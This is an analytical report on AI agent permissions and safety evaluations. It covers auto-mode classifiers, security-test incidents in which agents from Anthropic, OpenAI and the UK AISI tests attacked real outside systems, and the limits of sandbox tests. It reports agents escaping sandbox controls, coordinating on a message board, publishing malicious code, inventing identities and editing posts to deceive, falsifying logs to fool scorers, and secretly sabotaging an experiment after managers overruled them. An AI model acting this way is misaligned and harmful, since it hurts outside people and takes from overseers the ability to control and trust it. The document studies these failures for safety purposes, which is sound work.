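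These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each were seriously harmful. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Users may also have reserved manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems.

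The bias can favor the no-checks setting too. Careful developers may use bypass mode only inside isolated containers, where little can go wrong. Logs from those sessions would make running without checks look safer than it would be on an ordinary computer.

Anthropic's staggered rollout could help analysts partly avoid this problem. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans but remained optional on Enterprise plans. An analyst could compare how the rate of harm then changed on each kind of plan. The comparison would have to include every session, whatever its mode, because looking only at people who kept the default would reintroduce self-selection. The analyst would also have to assume that no other change affected only one kind of plan.

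Public incident reports also cannot show which approval setting is safest. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted real-world cases of AI misbehavior from October 2025 to March 2026. Without the number of sessions in which such cases could have occurred, the count cannot give a violation rate. An increase in cases could reflect greater use. Claude Code's user base alone doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

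### Auto mode on three incidents

Anthropic also tested auto mode on the records of three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security evaluations. Auto mode had not been running during the incidents. Anthropic gave auto mode's classifier the recorded actions and checked which it would have blocked. It also ran a limited number of continuations to see what the models did after a block.

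| Model | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Usual behavior after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Tried similar actions, which auto mode blocked again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stopped attacking the real target but kept gathering information |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic suggests that the 7% was so low because the record looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, in which participants break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Auto mode has instructions not to block the intended activities of such exercises. The same kind of action was authorized only against the practice systems, and the classifier mostly failed to distinguish these from real ones.

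Anthropic considers it unlikely that the attacks could have continued without the user knowing, because three blocks in a row bring back manual prompts. If the blocks were spread randomly through each record, three in a row would occur after an average of about seven actions for Mythos 5 and 11 for Opus 4.7. The internal model would usually reach the limit of 20 total blocks first, after nearly 300 actions, which is a long time for an attack to continue. The prompt also helps only if someone is there to answer it.

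The test also supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier. Another Anthropic monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Is approving every action safest?

Approving each action is probably safer than auto mode for people who read every prompt carefully, because they know what they meant by their requests, including limits they never wrote down. Anthropic itself calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers and does not recommend it as a replacement for human review of high-stakes systems.

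Few people seem to review prompts that carefully. In the tester study, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode let through 11%. Even if developers are several times more attentive with their own projects, auto mode could still catch more of the obvious dangers than they would. The independent test suggests this advantage may disappear when the danger depends on an unstated limit, since the checkers missed most of those actions too.

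Auto mode's advantage also shrinks if people respond to it by giving agents more work. At the tester study's rates, if an agent proposed about eight times as many dangerous actions in auto mode as under manual approval, the same number would get through. That could happen if a developer who used to supervise an agent for an hour now leaves it running all night.

Approval also works better when the person does more than say yes or no. In Lee and colleagues' tests, approval reduced violations only when the simulated user asked for the basis of each action.

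A sandbox's limits don't depend on anyone's attention, but an agent can still damage the files inside it, and many tasks need access to something outside it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company combines the approaches for its own staff, using a configuration that makes the sandbox mandatory, turns on Auto-review and requires approval for unfamiliar internet domains.

Nadia would face the same choice with her inbox. At setting two, she might have to approve thousands of changes and would probably end up clicking without reading. If she let the agent archive freely and ask only before permanent deletions, she would have far fewer prompts to read. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so she might still approve a harmful deletion. Removing permanent deletion from the agent's permission scope would protect her contracts even if she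 wasn't paying attention.

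## Tests in sandboxes and on the live internet

Removing a permission protects people only if the agent can no longer do what the permission allowed. In 2026, agents in security tests by the UK government, Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and companies, although the testers meant them to attack only practice targets. In each case, the agents had access to more than the testers intended them to use.

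Most of the experiments described so far took place in sandboxes, so these incidents are also rare evidence of how agents use broad permissions outside them.

### What a sandbox can vary and what it removes

In a sandbox, an experimenter can change one permission at a time, repeat a task hundreds of times and give an agent powers that would be reckless elsewhere. Nearly all controlled comparisons therefore come from sandboxes.

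The drawback is that the designer has to supply everything the agent encounters. If she doesn't think to include a stranger's server, the agent can't attack one. A sandbox also leaves out other people, who can increase or reduce the harm from misbehavior. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent published malicious software, and 15 outside computers installed it within about an hour. In the British tests, a human reviewer noticed that an agent's code was malicious and rejected it. A simulation could easily have left out either event, and so understated or overstated the harm.

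An agent may also be more likely to suspect a test in a sandbox than on the live internet. That suspicion may make it behave better than usual because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it expects no real consequences.

### Between a sandbox and the real world

*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) tested agents that had email accounts, a chat server, file storage, persistent memory and the ability to run system commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some cooperating with them and others trying to make them fail.

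The study documents eleven cases. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, damaged their own systems and used up computing resources. Some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent refused to give out a social security number from an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked to. Another agent tried to protect a secret for someone other than its owner. It had no tool for deleting the email that contained the secret, so it disabled its own email set-up, but the email stayed on the provider's server.

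These cases show failures that a simulation without other people would miss, such as confusion about whose instructions to follow. They don't provide a violation rate, because the researchers were looking for failures and chose which to describe. All the agents had broad access, so the study cannot show whether narrower access would have prevented the failures or only made them less damaging.

In a joint exercise published in January 2026, members of the international network of government AI institutes, including Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, ran open and closed models on tasks from public agent benchmarks. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led those on cybersecurity. The participants cared more about how to test agents than about how the models scored. One lesson was that evaluators should read an agent's trajectory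 as well as check its result. The exercise was not designed to measure how agents' behavior changes with their permissions.

### Access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total across two such networks. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

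Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents in ten of these runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten used its model Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
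| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends heavily on how many runs used Mythos 5. If the two named models had the same underlying rate and every run was independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore represent fewer than nine separate decisions to target outsiders. The 19 actions are even less independent, since most came from a single agent's sustained effort.

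In that run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then proposed a malicious change to a real, unrelated open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code.

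AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the agent.

Some of the prompts mistakenly barred the agent from the network it needed for the intended solution, so the task seemed impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such prompts. These are not the ten runs in which agents took unsanctioned action on the internet. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, which fits the evidence on repeated failure. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also targeted outsiders in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

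AISI had also not told the agents to stay off real targets or to avoid deceiving people. It explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The instruction might have prevented some of the attacks, but perhaps not all. In *Alignment investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) continued the run in simulation and added an explicit ban to Mythos 5's notes, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

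The attacks were unauthorized even though the instruction was missing. The agents were permitted to access almost any site on the internet, but AISI had given them that access to download tools and had authorized them to attack only the simulated network. The agents overstepped an implied limit, as in much of the overreach in the benchmarks.

### Access left open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed an incident on July 21, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 runs. In August the company found a fourth, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. It found no other case as serious.

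All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company. According to the prompts, the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the agent could look for the hidden text. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

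| Model | Runs | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic discovered it about seven months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry | 15 real systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
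| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's rate was about 1 in 12. These rates are almost useless for comparing the agents' safety, because every AISI run had internet access, while Anthropic's total covers all runs in which Claude could have obtained it. If the internet had been open in only 60 of Anthropic's runs, the rate would be 1 in 10. The total of 481 million records is an even worse denominator, because many of them had nothing to do with hacking.

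Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because it believed the agents had trusted the prompt and treated real systems as part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the agents wrote about their beliefs. It now thinks the agents dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly.

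The false statement in the prompt makes misbehavior harder to identify. An agent that believes it has no internet access could reasonably treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7's behavior is the hardest to excuse, because it recognized in all four runs that the company was real and did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.

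The internal model's decision to stop looks more encouraging, but it may have been luck, since the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. The different endings also don't show that newer models behave better, because the models faced different exercises and three of the four have only one run.

### Access gained by the agents

OpenAI's agents had no open internet access at the start. They were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI did not intend them to communicate. But the agents could install software packages through an internal service that could reach the internet.

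OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this narrow permission to gain much wider access. They used the package service as a message board and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

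The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The internal model did most of the damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, heavy agent activity knocked the package service offline. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on July 7. By July 8, agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

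Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were responsible, while investigating an alert about agents that had broken into its own research systems.

### What METR found

Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best counts of the agents involved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

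If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. About 58% of the agents that used the board joined the attack. The agents influenced one another, so these percentages don't estimate how often an isolated agent would attack. One agent started the board. Another found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and within hours hundreds were using it.

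Some agents also treated messages from other agents as permission. One recognized that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first continued as if authorized, although no agent had authority to approve an attack. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics.

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was over 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. METR found that the agents looking for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task.

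METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary reason was to search for solutions online. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task, but they believed the scorer would reject it unless they had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI agrees that this belief kept many agents going after they had the answer. But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

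The agents' attempts to deceive the scorer also affect how much evaluators can trust a trajectory. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. METR saw only small tests of this, and Greenblatt describes them as easy to notice. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Even so, a study that counts violations from an agent's own record needs a second record that the agent cannot change.

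METR's evidence has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. They looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13 and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

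METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI is sharing its records with METR for a separate review.

### Milder acts on ordinary websites

All of these agents were doing offensive security work, so they were supposed to break into computers, but they chose the wrong targets. Anthropic considers the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the agent to attack anything.

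*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes less serious acts on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

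Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and about two months passed before anyone detected and reported the incident. Submitting a form takes far less skill than breaking into a server, so a weak agent with internet access can still affect real people. A stronger spam filter or a less attentive police officer could have changed the outcome even if the agent had behaved the same way.

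These reports do not show how common such acts are. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta has also disclosed attacks by its models on real systems during testing. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models in the company's recent internal evaluations used several sandbox misconfigurations but did not compromise any outside systems as a result. Organizations that have not searched their records may have had undetected incidents, and even a deliberate search can miss a case, as Anthropic's first one did.

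### Internet access as a dose

The three sets of security incidents differ in how the agents came to have internet access.

| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the testers intended | Open internet, for downloading tools | None | Package installation only |
| Access the agents had | Open internet | Open internet | Open internet, after breaking through controls |
| Agents that attacked outsiders | 10 of 122 runs | 7 runs, out of an unknown number with access | About 700, out of tens of thousands |
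| Known effect on outsiders | Unwanted contact, but no real-world harm found | Stolen data and credentials, deleted records | Stolen data and credentials, compromised servers |

Internet access can greatly increase the severity of an agent's misbehavior. Publishing a malicious package in a sealed sandbox at worst spoils a test, but when an agent did it with internet access, malicious software ended up on 15 strangers' computers. Access also lets an agent look for help, credentials and targets that the task's designer never provided.

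The incidents do not show how agents' behavior changes with their level of access, because none of them included a matching group of runs that differed only in access. AISI gave all 122 runs open internet access, so its 8.2% rate covers only that level. Comparing this rate with OpenAI's participation figures would not isolate the effect of access either, because the models, tasks, prompts and numbers of agents all differed.

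Other conditions changed along with access, and any of them could have contributed to the attacks. The agents had long runs, reduced safeguards and difficult offensive tasks, some of which were impossible. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the harness and system prompt from its Codex product cut a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the level with a plain test prompt. Those experiments tested the effect of instructions and the harness, not the effect of access.

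OpenAI also varied how much reasoning agents did, which roughly tracks how long they worked, and found that a larger share used the message board as the amount of reasoning rose. This result doesn't show whether longer work made agents more inclined to use the board or just gave them more time to come across it.

For a proper comparison, an evaluator would give the same model the same tasks with no internet, with downloads from an approved list, and with what appears to be the open internet. Without a connection, the model could not complete an attack on real outsiders, so the evaluator would have to count attempted attacks as well as completed ones. The open internet would have to be a convincing simulation, since nobody should repeat these incidents on purpose. That brings back the problem of agents that behave differently when they suspect they are in a simulation.

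The OpenAI case raises a further difficulty because the agents changed their own level of access. The most damaging of these incidents belongs near the bottom of the scale by intended access, since the agents were only meant to install packages, but at the top by actual access. Using only the intended level would make tight permissions look dangerous, while using only the actual level would hide the fact that the agents broke the limit themselves. An evaluator therefore has to record both levels for every run and count any move from one to the other as an outcome.

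## Does behavior at low autonomy predict behavior at high autonomy?

After six clean months at setting three, Nadia might infer that her agent will also behave well at setting four. AI developers make a similar inference when they test a model under tight limits or in a sandbox, then release it to people who will give it broader access. The inference rests on four premises:

1. The low setting offers the agent the same temptations as the high one.
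2. The tests cover the situations that will matter later.
3. The agent acts the same way whether or not it thinks the situation is real.
4. There are enough runs to reveal rare acts.

All four conditions have to hold. A thousand clean runs are weak evidence if the agent was never tempted to misbehave in any of them, and five runs are too few to be much of a test even if the temptation was realistic.

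### Restraint or difficulty?

An agent may behave well at a low setting only because misbehaving there is difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios modeled on the British incident. Each scenario gave the agent a security exercise with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as a volunteer who maintains open-source software, and read the written reasoning of agents that didn't try.

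| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
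| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5's stated reason for holding back was mostly that the attack looked impractical. More tools and permissions remove practical barriers, so its score is a poor guide to what it would do with broader access. These stated reasons are only suggestive evidence, because many runs mixed several of them and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions.

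At low settings, the agent's instructions also tend to be recent. Anthropic replayed the record of Mythos 5's incident from points just before harmful acts, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the agent never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% when three did. An agent at Nadia's setting one acts within a minute or two of her request, while an agent that works all night may be hundreds of turns past it. Mythos 5 had already started to misbehave, so the drop may be smaller for an agent that has not.

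The harness can make rule-breaking more likely even when permissions stay the same. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models in the persistence experiment by Lee and colleagues, broke no rules in 48 unsupervised runs with a basic harness. When the harness also pushed it to keep working until the task was complete, it broke a rule in 13 of 48 runs. Eleven of the 13 violations came from one of the three tasks. Another task produced none in any condition, so an evaluator who used only that task would have missed the effect.

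### Situations nobody tested

Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it by having another model act out scenarios and look for misbehavior. In September 2026, after studying the four incidents in its security exercises, Anthropic concluded that these audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had turned up milder versions of the same behavior. Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. But Anthropic had never tested a security exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope.

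A gap in coverage may also have affected which of two trained versions of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. The first version's training included some tasks meant to teach limits. For example, a legitimate obstacle would make a task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic doubted the quality of these tasks and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It left them out of the second version's training and also penalized that version for asking unnecessary questions.

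The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between training runs. The tests therefore could not establish whether the two versions were equally safe. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

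A more targeted test could detect the effect of such training. After the incidents, Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios to measure biased reasoning, meaning interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A version trained from the same midpoint with more of the limit-setting tasks averaged about 2.8. Anthropic had rejected a different version, so the result does not show that the new test would have changed the decision.

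A test scenario refined on some models can miss failures in others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory where an agent objects to an experiment but its managers decide to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did. But the researchers had refined the scenario by trying it repeatedly on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that another model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version most likely to make it misbehave.

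### Two tests, two rankings

If misbehavior were a stable trait, a model that did badly on one test would tend to do badly on others, and gaps in test coverage would matter less. Two simulations that Anthropic built after the incidents roughly test this. In the capture-the-flag test, the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. A run counts as misbehavior if the agent does something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The sandbox-escape test assigns ordinary software and data tasks that the agent cannot finish without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. A run counts as misbehavior if the agent makes a concrete attempt to cross that boundary.

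| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag | Rank | Sandbox-escape attempts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 1 | 59% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 2 | 35% | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 3 | 0% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 4 | 15% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 5 | 70% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 6 | 48% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 7 | 56% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 8 | 26% | 6 |

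Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences here add up to 84, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 84) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0. Anthropic does not publish this correlation; we calculated it from the published rates. Someone who used the capture-the-flag results to choose the model least likely to attempt an escape would have picked Sonnet 5, which ranked third best on escape attempts. Mythos 5.1, the only model that never attempted an escape, had the third-worst capture-the-flag result.

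A correlation of zero among eight models is weak evidence that the behaviors are unrelated. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible. The correlation also uses ranks, which ignore the size of the differences, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are only one point apart on capture-the-flag. The correlation between the percentages is about 0.22, but it becomes slightly negative without Mythos 5. Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests order its models, because the results depend on details of the model that runs them. Both tests also put agents under strong temptation, so they compare different situations rather than low and high autonomy.

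Replays of the real incidents show a similar inconsistency within a single model. Anthropic placed Opus 5 at a decision point in each of three incident records and checked whether it took the harmful next step. It avoided that step in every replay of Mythos 5's record, about half the replays of Opus 4.7's, and almost none of the internal research model's. Each replay covered only one turn, and Opus 5 was continuing another model's work. Still, an evaluator with only one of these records could have concluded that Opus 5 was very safe or very dangerous, depending on which one.

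### Thinking the situation is fake

In the capture-the-flag test, agents committed severe harm only when they had described something about the situation as fake. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 committed severe harm in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely to conclude that the environment was simulated, and less likely to commit severe harm when they did conclude this.

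An encouraging interpretation of this result is that the agents would have stopped if they had believed that real people were involved. But an agent intent on finishing its task may also call the environment fake to justify what it was going to do anyway. The test cannot separate these explanations, partly because the agents were right that the environment was simulated.

The incident records are more informative because the systems were real. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognize the evidence but mostly failed to do so while pursuing the task.

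To test whether the agent's behavior would change with the evidence, Anthropic made the signs of a real system clearer just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, much the same as before. It abandoned its original route only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

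Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. It had recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the model's record with one of three additions.

| Addition to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass access controls | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
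| Registration record showing an established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real barely changed the attack rate, which makes sense because the agent already believed it was. Evidence that the attack was unauthorized cut the rate by two thirds, and a direct prohibition stopped the attack in every replay. A test with clearly stated limits would therefore make Opus 4.7 look much safer than it would be in a job where the limits are only implied.

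The internal research model's behavior depended more on whether it treated the situation as real. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays at the point where it had stopped its attack in the real incident. It stopped every time when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated.

These three models responded so differently that an evaluator cannot assume a more realistic test will change behavior in a particular direction. The rates also come from replays that began partway through an attack, so they do not measure how often the models would start one.

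### Asking the agent

Asking an agent what it would do is the easiest test to run and requires no autonomy. Järviniemi and colleagues compared models' answers with their actions at the same point in the British incident. They edited the summary of the agent's earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the targeted maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 pieces included.

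Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause real harm. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between answers and actions depends on the question, however. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap.

Answers can also depend on who the agent thinks will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to Anthropic's ordinary follow-up questions and in 27% when Anthropic promised in the question that no operator would see the answer.

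### Recognizing a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave worse or better than usual, and Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both in their 100 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Among Claude models, the attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the newer ones. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. The researchers cannot tell how much of the drop comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

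Researchers can measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior by removing that suspicion. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research did this and found that misbehavior reliably increased. Anthropic's replications would suggest the opposite, since harmful acts in them accompanied a belief that the situation was fake. The findings could both hold if the models in the OpenAI and Apollo work suspected that someone was judging them, while those in Anthropic's replications thought only that their actions had no consequences.

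Comparisons between runs are less conclusive. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that the scenario might be a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. Lynch and colleagues consider samples this small to be weak evidence either way.

Traditional tests are easy to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked copies of GPT-5.2 to classify records as tests or real use. The copies labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. They relied largely on obvious clues, such as questions that looked like an exam. This shows that the tests contained clues, but doesn't establish that the model detected them while working. In its reasoning,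 GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Tests that look like ordinary work may arouse less suspicion. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models mentioned a possible test less often during general research tasks than during tasks related to AI safety. A copy of Nadia's real mailbox is therefore a better test than an invented one full of emails that seem too important to be real.

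### How much do clean runs prove?

Even a test with the right temptations may be too small to reveal a rare act. Suppose the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

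p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three puts the upper bound on the true violation rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence, after 300 runs with no violations. If Nadia's agent ran once a night, six months without a violation would be about 180 runs, and the true rate could still be as high as 1.7%, or roughly six nights with a violation per year. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a violation.

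The ten models that never secretly sabotaged the experiment in the simulated laboratory had 200 clean runs between them. Pooled, these runs would allow a rate of 1.5%, but pooling assumes that all ten models have the same rate. Each model had only 20 runs, which allow a rate of about 14%. (The rule of three gives 15%, because it is slightly too high for small samples.)

Repeated runs of the same task provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. Suppose an evaluator runs 30 tasks ten times each, and an agent either always or never overreaches on a given task. The 300 runs then contain only 30 independent observations, so even if none of them shows overreach, the agent could still overreach on up to about 10% of similar tasks. Real agents are less consistent than this, but their overreach does tend to be concentrated in particular tasks.

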